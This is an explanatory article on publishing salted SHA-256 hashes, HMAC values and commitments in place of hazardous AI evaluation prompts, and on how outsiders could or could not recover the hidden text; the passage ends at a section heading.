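# Salted SHA-256 hashes as stand-ins for hazardous evaluation items, and whether the hidden text can be recovered

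## What is a salted hash, and why publish one in place of a prompt?

A salted hash is a fixed-length code that a computer calculates from a text and an added string, the salt. The same text and salt always give the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to run the calculation backwards. Websites use salted hashes to check passwords without storing the passwords. Similarly, researchers who test AI systems on dangerous subjects can publish the hash of a test prompt when they do not want to publish the prompt. Whether an outsider can recover the prompt depends mostly on how guessable its wording is and who knows the salt.

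In most AI testing, evaluators publish their questions so that others can repeat the test and judge whether the questions were any good. But if the test measures how often a language model gives usable help with pathogens, publishing the questions would give every reader a list of carefully chosen questions about causing harm. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating the dangerous capabilities of language models, addresses this by splitting its release into two tiers. The code, redacted prompt templates and aggregate results are public, while the harm queries, question banks, full prompt wording and raw model outputs stay under controlled access, partly because they are hazardous.

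The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of danger an information hazard, a risk of harm from the spread of true information. The expertise and accuracy that make test items good also make them hazardous. In *Hashmarks*, an early proposal for hashing the answers to such tests, Bricman (2023) pointed out that a set of bioterrorism questions with correct answers would amount to a public "FAQ" on the subject. A question can be hazardous even without its answer, because a well-informed question often reveals which step matters.

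If evaluators withhold the prompts, though, readers cannot tell whether two papers used the same items, or whether an evaluator quietly dropped the ones with awkward results. Publishing hashes is an attempt to let readers check some of this.

### From a sentence to a hash

A hash function takes an input of any length and returns an output of fixed length. SHA-256, which the US standards agency NIST published as a standard in 2002, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f). The function has no secret part, so anyone can run it on any computer. Here is a harmless sentence, without a full stop at the end, and its SHA-256 hash:

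The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog

`d7a8fbb307d7809469ca9abcb0082e4f8d5651e46d3cdb762d02d0bf37c9e592`

With a full stop added, the hash becomes:

`ef537f25c895bfa782526529a9b63d97aa631564d5d789c2b765448c8635fb6c`

Adding one character to the sentence changed 136 of the hash's 256 bits, close to the 128 expected between two random codes. Someone who saw only the hashes could not tell that the sentences were nearly identical. An attacker therefore cannot recover a hidden text by gradually correcting a guess, because a guess that is wrong by one comma gives no more sign of being close than a guess about another subject. A stray space in an honest user's copy of a prompt also produces a mismatch.

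Cryptographers want such a function to have three properties. NIST's definition, which *Hash chaining degrades security at Facebook* (2025) quotes, includes two of them, one-wayness and collision resistance.

One-wayness, or preimage resistance, means that someone who has only a hash cannot feasibly find any text that produces it. A blind search against SHA-256 would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. But this protects only inputs that the attacker cannot predict. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a proposal for inspecting AI data centres by hashing their traffic, points out that if only ten inputs are possible, the inspector can hash all ten in advance and see which one matches. This recovers the text without any flaw in the hash function.

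Second-preimage resistance means that someone who has one prompt cannot feasibly find a different prompt with the same hash. A person who holds a released item therefore cannot pass off an altered version as the original.

Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same hash. It is a stronger requirement because the attacker can choose both inputs. Without it, an evaluator could prepare an easy prompt and a hard prompt with the same hash, publish the hash, and later reveal whichever prompt suited the results. A brute-force search for a SHA-256 collision takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is far fewer than 2²⁵⁶ but still infeasible.

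### What the salt adds

A salt is extra text added to the input before the function runs. The second hash above is a salted hash of the first sentence, with a full stop as the salt. Real salts are longer and often random.

The practice comes from password storage. Without salts, an attacker could hash a list of common passwords once, save the results, and look up every stolen hash in that table. As Bricman explains, a different salt for each user makes the table useless, even if the attacker can read the salts, because the attacker has to hash the list again for each salt.

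For an evaluation, the important choice is whether to publish the salt with the hashes or keep it secret. Anyone can use a public salt to test a guess at the hidden text, while a private salt limits that test to the people who hold it.

Published designs use both public and private salts. In Bricman's scheme, each question serves as the salt for its own answer, so the salts are public because the questions are. *VeriX-Anon* (2026) uses a private salt to help check whether a cloud company has properly anonymised a dataset. The data owner plants some artificial and duplicate records among the genuine ones and identifies every record by the SHA-256 hash of the secret salt, the record's role (genuine or planted), its number and its contents. The owner can recompute any identifier later without storing a random value for each. If the company, which has the records, also knew the salt, it could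 find the planted ones by trying the few possible roles on each record.

### Naming, checking, fixing and hiding

A published hash can name an item, let someone who holds the text check that it is the right text, fix the text in advance so that its author cannot change it later, and hide the text from people who do not have it. A hash may do the first three well and still fail to hide the text.

Naming is the least demanding of these. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested small language models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions whose creators restrict access to it. His project never stores the question text. Each record holds a hash of the prompt, and by comparing hashes he could confirm that two models had received the same prompts on all 198 problems. (The models restated the questions in their own answers, so he kept the raw outputs restricted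 all the same.)

An item can also be named with a readable code instead of a hash. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark that allows for redacted prompts in its release, uses codes such as C1-S1-AF-V2, which denotes the second "academic framing" variant of the first scenario in the pathogen domain. Such a code is more informative than a hash and easier to use, but it is not tied to the prompt's wording, so it stays the same if someone edits the prompt.

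That tie lets readers check a text against its published hash, and most recent papers that print hashes of unreleased text do so for this purpose. Saidi (2026), in *MutMem V2*, published a long-term memory system for AI agents and the evidence for its results. The public package contains lists of the test data, download tools and hashes, but none of the text of the four outside benchmark sources, which stays under its original licences. A reader can download the text from its source and compare its hash with the published one. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) lists the SHA-256 values of 28 saved source files, which its corresponding author will send on request, so that recipients can confirm they have the files the study used. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives hashes of files in a closed repository, which readers can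 use only after a planned public export. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) prints one hash for its model inputs and another for its reference labels, but leaves the restricted clinical text out of the package. Its hashes also document that two different models worked from identical inputs.

The same idea can guard against tampering by researchers. *Data-NoMAD* (2025) is a tool for social scientists that hashes each column of a survey dataset and stores the hashes in a database. Anyone who later receives the dataset can check whether a column still matches its stored hash.

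A hash can also fix a text in advance. Cryptographers call a published value a commitment if it fixes a hidden text and lets its holder prove later what the text was. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) gives the hashes of four lists of predictions, sealed on 1 September 2026. Once the outcomes are known, a reader can hash the disclosed lists and check that nobody improved them after that date. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of language models on medical physics calculations, commits to 1,200 hidden items with a single hash of their sorted identifiers and parameters. Its developers generate the items from a secret 32-byte key and can generate a new set from another key if the items leak.

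A commitment to each item separately allows an audit by sample. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, designed one for private AI benchmarks. The benchmark's owner draws a 32-byte secret salt for every item and publishes

*c* = SHA-256(*tag* ‖ *s* ‖ *h*),

where *h* is the item's own SHA-256 hash, *s* is its salt, *tag* is a fixed label that marks the purpose of the calculation, and ‖ means that one string follows another. A public source of random numbers later picks some of the items. The owner must then reveal those items with their salts, and anyone can recompute *c*.

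This design also shows most clearly that hiding the items is separate from fixing them. To fix the items, Karamuk and colleagues rely on SHA-256's collision resistance and second-preimage resistance, which hold whether or not the salts are secret. To hide the items, they must also assume that the salts are secret and unpredictable, and that SHA-256 behaves like an ideal random function. If the owner published all the salts on the first day, the commitments would bind the owner just as tightly, but any outsider could start testing guesses.

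In two other papers, plain hashes also fail to hide the input, so each method adds a further measure. *Proof in a Bottle* (2026) concerns secrets that their owner splits into shares for safekeeping. If the owner publishes plain hashes of the shares, anyone can confirm a guessed share with one calculation, so the fix is to give each share a secret random salt. *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing* (2026) describes a way to share data about copyrighted novels with people who own the books, by hashing the text word by word. Anyone could reverse plain SHA-256 hashes with a table of the hashes of every word in the language, so the method shortens the hashes until several words share each one. People who own the book can still match the hashes to the words in their copy, as intended.

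### Hashes and hazardous prompts

Recent practice therefore offers plenty of support for using hashes as names, checks and commitments, but rather little for using them to keep a dangerous text from a determined reader. Most of these papers withheld text to comply with a licence, protect patient privacy or keep test items out of training data. Some of the hashed text was not secret, such as the benchmark text behind *MutMem V2*, which is available from its original publishers.

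The closest case to the evaluator's problem is *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of whether detectors based on a model's internal activity can distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic. It used 450 pairs of requests, some containing sensitive or dual-use instructions. The public data replace the wording with opaque identifiers for requests and pairs and, in some files, hashes of the pairs. The release statement does not mention a salt. It acknowledges that someone who already has the private data could link released records back to it, and does not claim to prevent this.

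Evaluations on hazardous subjects more often restrict access to the text than publish a hash of it. In *BioRefusalAudit*, DeLeeuw (2026) sorted 75 biology prompts by risk. The 53 benign and dual-use prompts are public, but users must sign an attestation to see the 22 nearest to real hazards. DeLeeuw did not use hashes. Bricman proposes publishing salted hashes of the answers while leaving the questions public. Karamuk and colleagues designed their scheme to address leaks into training data. It would also work for hazardous prompts, since an item can be any file, but they have not yet reported on a real deployment.

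As of December 2026, no published evaluation appears to use different salts for different items, such as a public salt for mild prompts and a private salt for the worst. This design would let outsiders check the mild items without asking permission, while preventing anyone outside the project from testing guesses about the others. Since there is no convention for it, a reader who finds two kinds of salted hash in a dataset has to look for the publisher's explanation of what each salt is for.

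## How is a hashed identifier made, and what can others check with it?

A reader who has both an item and its salt may still fail to reproduce the published hash, because SHA-256 works on bytes and the same visible text can correspond to different bytes. The publisher therefore has to specify how to convert the text to bytes, as well as the salt, and then decide how much of the hash to print.

### Fixing the bytes

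A character encoding is a rule for storing text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The word "café" takes four bytes in Windows-1252, an older encoding, and five in UTF-8, the usual one today, because UTF-8 stores the é as two bytes. Even within UTF-8, the same word can be stored differently, because Unicode, the standard list of characters behind it, has two ways to write é, either as a single character or as a plain e followed by a separate accent. The two look identical but are stored as different bytes, so their hashes differ. Unicode normalisation converts a whole text to one form, and the form called NFC uses the single character.

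Line endings cause the same trouble. Windows programs usually end a line with two invisible characters, while Linux and macOS programs use one. Many text editors also add a line break at the end of a file. NoCherry's *Hashing Specification*, an early draft for the audit scheme of Karamuk and colleagues, gives test values for the word "hello". Without a line break, the file has five bytes and this hash:

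`2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824`

With a line break, it has six bytes and this one:

`5891b5b522d5df086d0ff0b110fbd9d21bb4fc7163af34d08286a2e846f6be03`

NoCherry hashes the bytes of each file exactly as they are, so anyone can check a file with the standard command `sha256sum`. (The version-control program Git produces a different hash for the same file because it adds a short header before hashing.) But a copy saved on another system may not match. A publisher can instead clean up the text before hashing, for example by converting it to UTF-8 and NFC, using one kind of line ending and deleting spaces at the ends of lines. Genuine copies will then match more often, but only if everyone applies the same rules. Cleaning can also erase a difference that matters. A language model may answer a prompt differently if the prompt ends in a space, so two prompts that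 get different answers could end up with the same hash.

Many items have several parts, such as a question, a list of options and a reference answer. Evaluators often store these in JSON, a text format that allows different orders and spacing for the same content, so the same item can produce different hashes. The usual solution is a canonical form, which permits only one way to write each document. Anthropic (2026) uses one in a public ledger of security flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software. The ledger lists a hash of each flaw's details, and Anthropic publishes the details only after the software's maintainers have had time to fix the flaw. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each document has sorted fields, no spaces between elements, UTF-8 encoding, and the value "null" for anything unknown. The document contains a SHA-256 hash of the code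 that demonstrates the flaw instead of the code itself, so Anthropic can reveal the document for checking without releasing the code.

The publisher also has to decide how much of the input counts as the item. A language model often receives a system prompt, or standing instructions, before the user's question. If the hash covers only the question, two studies can report the same hash even though their models read different text. A similar case appears in *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?*, where the input hash matched across the two models, but one of them, Qwen, also received a system-level instruction about the format of its answers. The match was correct for the text the hash covered. An evaluator who wants to identify the complete request should hash the system prompt, any earlier turns and any attachments along with the question. The evaluator can also publish a second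 hash for the question alone, so that readers can compare the same question under different system prompts.

### Adding the tag and the salt

Once the bytes are fixed, the publisher combines them with the salt and usually with a purpose tag, a fixed label such as "prompt" or "answer". If a project used one salt for its prompts and reference answers without tags, a prompt and an answer with the same wording would have the same hash, and a reader could mistake one for the other. NIST's *SHA-3 Derived Functions*, a standard for a newer family of hash functions, calls this separation of uses "domain separation". In its example, a user labels one calculation "key fingerprint" and another "email signature", so the two give unrelated results even on the same input. A tag can also include a version number to separate hashes made under old and new rules.

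The parts need clear boundaries. Here are two harmless pairs of salt and item:

- salt `set1`, item `12 eggs make how many omelettes?`
- salt `set11`, item `2 eggs make how many omelettes?`

If the publisher joins the salt to the item with nothing between them, both pairs become `set112 eggs make how many omelettes?` and have the same hash. The owner could test models on the question about 12 eggs and later claim to have asked the one about 2. This requires no collision in SHA-256, because the function receives the same input both times.

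The standard remedy is to write the length of each part in front of it. NIST illustrates the problem with the pairs ("abc", "d") and ("ab", "cd"), which both join to "abcd". Its TupleHash function puts the length in bits before each string, so the first pair becomes [24]abc[8]d and the second [16]ab[16]cd. The same encoding works with SHA-256:

*hash* = SHA-256(len(*tag*) ‖ *tag* ‖ len(*salt*) ‖ *salt* ‖ len(*item*) ‖ *item*),

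where each len is the length of the part that follows, written in a fixed number of bytes. Fixed-length parts achieve the same result without the lengths. In the formula of Karamuk and colleagues, the salt is always 32 bytes and so is the item's own hash, and the tag never changes, so there is only one way to divide the input.

The publisher must also state whether the salt is hashed as raw bytes or as printed characters. A salt of 32 random bytes is printed as 64 characters, and hashing those characters gives a different result from hashing the bytes. NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Protocol Specification*, another early draft, joins two hashes in one of its calculations and specifies that they are entered as printed characters. Without that note, a second programmer could easily have used the raw bytes and found that nothing matched. Published test values are a good safeguard because programmers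 can check their code against them before blaming a mismatch on the item.

### Shortening the result

A full SHA-256 hash is 64 characters long, which is awkward in a table. Publishers can shorten it to the first few characters, but this makes it more likely that two different items will share a code by accident.

Among *n* items there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or about *n*²/2. If a code has *b* bits, any two different items match with probability 1/2^*b*. The chance of at least one accidental match is therefore about

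*n*² / 2^(*b*+1),

as long as the result is well below 1. This is called the birthday estimate, after the puzzle about how many people a room must hold before two of them probably share a birthday. For 10,000 items, *n*² is 100 million, and the estimate gives:

| Bits kept | Printed characters | Chance of any accidental match |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 1.2%, or about 1 in 86 |
| 64 | 16 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹², or about 1 in 370 billion |
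| 256 | 64 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |

Anthropic's summary list shows the first 12 characters of each hash, which is 48 bits. The ledger held 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026, and the chance that any two of them would look the same in the list is about 1 in 10 million. Doubling the number of entries would quadruple that chance.

These figures apply only to accidental matches. Someone who wants two texts to share a code can keep making small changes to both, such as adding a comma or swapping a synonym, until a pair matches. This takes around 80,000 attempts with 32-bit codes and around five billion with 64-bit codes, which a desktop computer can easily make. A 64-bit code is long enough to name an item, but an evaluator who wants to prove that a prompt has not changed should publish the full hash.

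### What a match shows

Someone who has the text, the salt and the rules can recompute the hash. If the full hash matches the published one, the text is almost certainly the one the publisher hashed, byte for byte. Two laboratories can compare hashes to check whether they tested the same prompts, provided they used the same salt and rules. With different salts, identical prompts have unrelated hashes.

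A match doesn't show whether the question was a good one, whether anyone put it to a model, or whether the reported score is right. It also links the text only to what the publisher hashed, which may itself be a copy. For example, *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* lists hashes of 28 files, which hold the text of 27 policy documents from AI companies' websites and an alternative text for one chart. The researchers hashed these saved files on 12 October 2026 but did not record hashes of the original screens or PDFs, so a reader whose files all match still has to trust that the researchers copied the text correctly.

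A mismatch doesn't show how much a text has changed. One of the 28 files is a copy of xAI's privacy policy, which the company updated on 11 October, after the researchers had saved it. A reader who hashed the text of the new page would get a mismatch, but couldn't tell from it whether the company had rewritten the policy or corrected a date. The researchers had to compare the versions directly, and found changes to a short name, some dates, a paragraph about payments and one other sentence, none of which affected their analysis.

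Hashes cannot be used to detect paraphrases, because changing the wording changes the hash. "How long should I boil an egg?" and "What is the right boiling time for an egg?" have unrelated hashes, although they mean the same thing. Evaluators therefore cannot use whole-item hashes to find reworded copies of their prompts in a model's training data, or to discover that two projects have slightly different versions of the same prompt.

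Hashing smaller pieces helps a little. *Data-NoMAD*, the tool for survey data, hashes each column separately. In its worked example, a researcher changes one respondent's favourite colour from green to brown, and the tool reports that the colour column has changed, but not which answer. Bahuguna used even smaller pieces to check whether his release contained any restricted questions. He hashed the questions in short runs of consecutive words (*n*-grams) and scanned the files for matches. The scan of the raw results found 5,669 matches in 198 files and blocked the release. A hash of each complete question would have missed these, because the models had restated the questions inside longer answers. However, short pieces are easier to guess, and Karamuk and colleagues point out that rephrased test items can still evade *n*-gram checks.

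### Random identifiers

A publisher who only needs to name items can give each one a random identifier instead of a hash. A common choice is a random UUID, which contains 122 random bits, so it is very unlikely to repeat by accident. Since the publisher creates it without using the text, it reveals nothing about the text. An attacker who guesses the prompt correctly can't use the identifier to confirm the guess, even if the prompt is only one word long.

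An identifier that isn't computed from the prompt can't be used to verify the prompt's text, because it stays the same if the owner replaces the prompt. Two laboratories with the same prompt will have different identifiers for it and can't discover the match without talking to each other. The owner also needs a private table linking identifiers to prompts, and if the table is lost, the identifiers become useless.

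NoCherry's draft protocol uses both random and hash-based names. When an owner reveals some items, the server gives the reveal a random UUID so that users can look it up. This UUID has "no cryptographic significance", according to the draft. The protocol names each committed list by a hash of its contents, so every server that receives the list can compute the same name without consulting the others, and anyone can check the list against that name.

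A random identifier is enough for many evaluations. Readers who only want to follow item 47 from one results table to another do not need to check its wording, and a hash would give an attacker something to test guesses against without helping those readers. A readable code is more useful if readers want to group results. The codes in *BioDisclose*, for instance, let users add up results by scenario or by type of rhetorical framing without seeing the prompts. An owner who wants to prove something about the text later can publish a commitment next to either kind of identifier.

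### Committing to items before a random draw

A commitment is most useful when readers know how early it was made, but the "date committed" in the ledger of security flaws does not establish this alone. Anthropic takes that date from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than when anyone computed or listed the hash. A reader who saved a copy of the ledger in October can be sure that the hashes in it existed by then. If Anthropic edits the details of a flaw, it adds a new entry with a new hash and keeps the old hash on the list, marked "withdrawn".

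Even a well-dated commitment leaves the owner free to choose which items to reveal. An evaluator with 1,000 hidden prompts could show reviewers the 20 best. NoCherry, the scheme that Karamuk and colleagues published in November 2026, prevents this by leaving the choice to a public random draw:

1. The owner makes a commitment to each item from its hash and a secret salt, and signs the list of commitments together with the sampling rate.
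2. The owner sends the signed list to several independent servers. Each server records when the list arrived, without seeing the items.
3. A public source of randomness publishes a new value. A fixed calculation from this value and the list picks the sample, and anyone can repeat the calculation.
4. The owner opens the sampled items by publishing each file with its salt. Anyone can then recompute the commitment and look for it in the list.

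The order of the steps prevents cheating because the owner has to fix the items while the draw is still unpredictable. The random values come from drand, a network of independent organisations that publishes one every three seconds. The owner's signature covers the number of the current round, and the draw uses the value from two rounds later. A server rejects any list that arrives less than a second before that value is due. Readers must trust that too few members of the network collude to control its output, and that at least one of the servers they rely on reports the true arrival time.

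Because every item has its own secret salt, opening one item does not help outsiders test guesses about the others. The earlier draft of NoCherry published unsalted hashes, so outsiders could test guesses about every file. Adding salts takes very little time. Karamuk and colleagues salted and committed 100,000 items in a fifth of a second on a laptop. Their software derives all the salts from one secret, so the owner only has to keep that secret safe.

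How well the audit works depends on how many items are bad, meaning fabricated, flawed or impossible to reveal. If the draw picks each item independently with probability *p*, and *k* items are bad, the chance of picking at least one bad item is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

At a sampling rate of 10%, an audit catches fifty bad items with probability above 0.99, but a single bad item with probability only 0.10. The size of the set hardly matters, as the figures that Karamuk and colleagues give for samples of exactly 10% show:

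| Items in the set | 1 bad item | 5 bad items | 10 bad items | 50 bad items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.416 | 0.670 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.410 | 0.653 | 0.996 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.410 | 0.651 | 0.995 |

The figures assume that reviewers recognise bad items and count any item the owner fails to open as bad. They suggest that an audit would almost certainly catch an evaluator who padded a benchmark with hundreds of worthless prompts, but would probably miss one who tampered with two or three. A penalty can partly make up for this. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that a 10% audit deters an owner who cares only about the average outcome from hiding one bad item if the penalty for being caught is at least nine times the gain from cheating.

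An owner could also cheat by repeating the draw. Changing the salts or the order of the items produces a new list and a new sample, so the owner could register several lists and show only the one with the best result. With ten bad items among 1,000, five secret attempts raise the chance of getting a sample with no bad items from 0.35 to 0.88. To prevent this, the auditor and the owner agree in advance on a name for the audit, and each server accepts only one list under that name. The auditor then asks the servers directly which list they received, so the owner cannot hide a bad draw and blame a technical fault. The protection fails if the auditor later accepts a different name.

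No draw can reveal what the owner left out before committing. If an evaluator deletes forty prompts with awkward results and commits to the other 960, every check will succeed. *Data-NoMAD* has the same gap, since researchers can permanently delete survey responses on the original platform before the tool hashes anything. Committing before the first test run would help, because the evaluator could not yet know which prompts would turn out badly. But outsiders cannot rule out an earlier private run. Committing to the prompts also does not prevent later changes to the models' answers. The first planned use of NoCherry is a shared benchmark for video, in which the participating institutions will commit to the generated responses as well as the test cases.

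The final step is a problem for hazardous prompts because opening an item publishes it. A 10% audit of 1,000 prompts would release about 100, and five independent audits of the same set would release about 41%. An evaluator could instead open the sampled items only to authorized reviewers. The public could still use the list of hashes and the random value to confirm that the draw was fair, but would have to trust the reviewers about what the prompts contained.

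## What changes when the salt is public, shared or secret?

Outsiders can also try to guess items the owner has not opened. Whether they can check their guesses depends on who knows the salt and whether the items share it. The table compares five arrangements, assuming that public salts are new and private salts are long and random.

| Arrangement | Who can test a guess? | Do tables made in advance help? | Do equal texts have equal hashes? | What does one leaked salt expose to guessing? |
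|---|---|---|---|---|
| No salt | Anyone | Yes, against every unsalted set | Yes, even across projects | There is no salt to leak |
| One public salt for the set | Anyone | No | Yes, within the set | Nothing more |
| A public salt per item | Anyone | No | No | Nothing more |
| One private salt for the set | Anyone who holds the salt | No | Yes, within the set | Every item |
| A private salt per item | Anyone who holds that item's salt | No | No | One item |

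A leaked salt does not reveal any text directly, but whoever has it can test guesses.

### Why a public salt does not stop guessing

Someone who has a hash can compare it with the hashes of likely texts. In *GOTCHA Password Hackers!*, Blocki, Blum and Datta (2013) call this an offline dictionary attack. A website can lock an account after a few wrong passwords, but that doesn't stop an attacker who has the password's hash and can test guesses on another computer. Attackers usually have to break into a website to get its hashes, whereas anyone can get the hashes that an evaluator publishes.

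Suppose an attacker has a list of a million candidate prompts and wants to test them against 1,000 published hashes. Without a salt, one table of hashes made in advance works against every set, as with unsalted passwords. If the whole set shares one public salt, the attacker has to hash the list again after the salt appears, which takes a million hashes, and can look up each result among all 1,000 published ones. If each item has its own public salt, the attacker has to hash the list once per item. That is a billion hashes in total, which would take a twentieth of a second on a machine that computes 20 billion a second.

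A public salt therefore makes any hashes an attacker computed before learning it useless, but it doesn't prevent an attack on the published set. The attacker can still spend months writing plausible prompts before the hashes appear, then hash them once the salt is public. Writing a good list is probably most of the work in guessing test prompts, unlike passwords.

A public salt protects against precomputed tables only if it is new. If a project reuses last year's public salt or uses its own name as the salt, an attacker can prepare the table before the project publishes the new hashes.

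Public salts can be short because they only need to differ from one another. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, which cover password storage, require websites to use a salt of at least 32 bits and store it with the hash. An evaluator could easily mistake this for advice on private salts, for which 32 bits is far too short.

### How a long private salt protects even a one-word answer

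Suppose everyone knows that a hidden answer is either "yes" or "no". If the salt is public, an attacker can find out which by computing two hashes. If the salt is 128 random bits and kept secret, the attacker also has to guess the salt, so knowing that there are only two possible answers hardly helps.

Cryptographers usually analyse this in the random-oracle model, which treats the hash function as ideal, meaning that its output for each new input is an independent random value. In this model, the published hash gives an attacker no information about the text until the attacker tries the correct salt and text together. A random *k*-bit salt has 2^*k* possible values, so each attempt includes the right one with probability 1/2^*k*. After *q* attempts, the attacker's chance of success is at most about

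*q* / 2^*k*.

This formula does not include the number of possible texts. An attacker who is certain of the text still has to find the salt to confirm it. A long private salt therefore also hides whether a known text is in the set.

*Proof in a Bottle* proves a bound of this kind for its salted shares of a secret. If a group of shareholders too small to reconstruct the secret pools everything its members know, including their own salts, their advantage in finding the secret is at most on the order of *q*/2^*k*. Their salts do not help them because the owner chose every salt independently.

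With a 128-bit salt, a million machines each making 20 billion attempts a second for ten years would have about a 1 in 50 trillion chance of success. A large quantum computer running Grover's algorithm could cut the search for a *k*-bit salt to roughly 2^(*k*/2) steps. A 128-bit salt would then take about 2⁶⁴ steps and a 256-bit salt about 2¹²⁸, which is still infeasible. Published hashes may stay available for decades, so 256 bits is a sensible choice, and Karamuk and colleagues use that length. *Proof in a Bottle* recommends a salt twice as long as the hash, which would be 512 bits for SHA-256.

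RFC 9901, an internet standard published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2025, already relies on a private salt for each item. It describes a digital credential that lists hashes in place of facts such as a name or date of birth. The credential's holder proves a fact by revealing it with its salt, and the recipient recomputes the hash. Living people have only about 40,000 possible dates of birth, so without a salt anyone who saw the credential could try them all. The standard requires a new random salt for each fact and recommends at least 128 random bits. It also requires that the remaining salts stay unguessable after some are revealed.

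The bound holds only if the salt is unpredictable, and a long salt can still be predictable. *VA-DAR* (Wang, 2026) addresses a similar problem in a design for recovering cryptocurrency wallets. Users find their encrypted backups through a public registry, using an email address and a passphrase. If the registry listed email addresses hashed with one public salt, anyone could hash a list of addresses and find out who had a wallet. Wang instead uses a keyed hash, which can't be computed without a secret key derived from the user's passphrase. An outsider who knows the address must still guess the passphrase.

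Wang proves that an attacker's advantage is at most about *q*/2^*μ*, where *μ* is the passphrase's min-entropy, meaning that the most likely passphrase has a probability of no more than 1/2^*μ*. For a random key, *μ* equals the length in bits, but for a phrase a person made up, it is usually much smaller. The salt `omelette-eval-2026` is 144 bits long, yet someone who knew the project's name and subject might guess it within a few thousand attempts.

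### How a short shared salt fails

Suppose a project gives 500 items the same private 32-bit salt and prints one of the items in its paper as an example. An attacker can hash that item with each of the 2³² possible salts, about 4.3 billion, and compare the results with the published hashes. At 20 billion hashes a second, this takes at most about 0.21 seconds. A false match is practically impossible with full SHA-256 hashes, so the attacker learns the salt and can test guesses about the other 499 items, just as if the salt had been public.

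An attacker can also get the text of one item if the project borrowed it from a public benchmark or if the attacker once reviewed part of the set.

Without a known item, the attacker has to try every candidate text with every salt. For a million candidates, this takes about two and a half days on the same machine. The attacker needs to guess only one of the 500 items correctly, because the first match reveals the salt they all share. If each item had its own 32-bit salt, a match would reveal the salt for that item only, but an attacker could still run the same two-and-a-half-day search against any item they chose.

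Longer salts quickly put the search out of reach:

| Private salt | Time to try every value on a known item, at 20 billion hashes a second |
|---|---|
| 32 random bits | 0.21 seconds |
| Eight random lower-case letters | 10 seconds |
| 64 random bits | 29 years |
| 128 random bits | 5 × 10²⁰ years |

The 64-bit figure is less comfortable than it looks, because a thousand such machines would finish in 11 days.

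Making the shared salt longer prevents the search but doesn't solve the other problems of sharing. To publicly prove what one mild prompt says, the owner has to reveal the private salt, and outsiders can then test guesses about every other prompt, including the most hazardous ones. Repeated prompts also have identical hashes, so an outsider who learns the text of one copy knows the text of the others.

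Some projects have good reasons to share a salt, such as comparing lists of hashes with another laboratory to find common prompts, but sharing also lets each laboratory test guesses about the other's prompts. A project that uses one secret but does not need to compare lists can add each item's number to the hashed input, as *VeriX-Anon* does with its records. Equal texts then have different hashes, although a leak of the secret still exposes the whole set.

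### Why HMAC is better than joining the key to the text

A private salt that is long and random is effectively a secret key, and the standard way to combine a key with a text is HMAC. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft NIST specification, define it as

HMAC(*K*, *M*) = *H*((*K*₀ ⊕ *opad*) ‖ *H*((*K*₀ ⊕ *ipad*) ‖ *M*)),

where *K* is the key, *M* is the text and *H* is the hash function. With SHA-256, the calculation goes as follows:

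1. Add zeros to the end of the key until it is 64 bytes long. This gives *K*₀.
2. Combine *K*₀ with *ipad*, a fixed pattern of 64 bytes. The symbol ⊕ means flipping each bit of *K*₀ where the pattern has a 1.
3. Put the result in front of the text and hash them together.
4. Combine *K*₀ with a different fixed pattern, *opad*, put the result in front of the hash from step 3, and hash again.

With the key `key` and the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the result is:

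`f7bc83f430538424b13298e6aa6fb143ef4d59a14946175997479dbc2d1a3cd8`

This value has no visible relation to the sentence's ordinary SHA-256 hash. The key is only for demonstration, since an attacker who knew the sentence could find the key by trying all 17,576 combinations of three lower-case letters.

HMAC's second round of hashing prevents a length-extension attack. SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks and updates a 256-bit internal state after each one. The final state is the hash. If a publisher computes only SHA-256(*K* ‖ *M*), anyone who sees the hash can load it as the internal state and process more blocks. This gives them a valid hash of the key, the text, some padding and an ending of their choice. They need the combined length of the key and text, but neither the key nor the text. HMAC's outer hash hides the state they would need.

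This attack is serious for messages such as payment orders, because a forger could add to an order and produce a valid code for it. It matters much less for a list of hidden prompts, since extending a hash does not reveal the text. Putting each part's length before that part also blocks the attack, because the extended text no longer matches the stated length. HMAC is still the better choice because standard software libraries include it and it leaves the programmer fewer details to get wrong. It also has a security proof that does not require treating all of SHA-256 as ideal. According to Sönmez Turan and Brandão, it is enough to assume that the step that processes each block behaves like a random function to anyone without the key.

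HMAC separates the key from the text but does not mark boundaries within the text, so a publisher who includes a tag or an item number must still encode their lengths. HMAC also gives equal hashes for equal texts under the same key. The draft requires keys of at least 128 bits and advises against keys longer than a block, which HMAC shortens by hashing. Because HMAC pads short keys with zeros, a short key and the same key with a zero added at the end give identical results. Fixing the key's length avoids disputes about which of the two keys the owner used.

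The current HMAC standard is FIPS 198-1. In June 2025 NIST proposed withdrawing it and moving its content to a new publication, partly to cover newer hash functions.

### Generating, storing and sharing the salt

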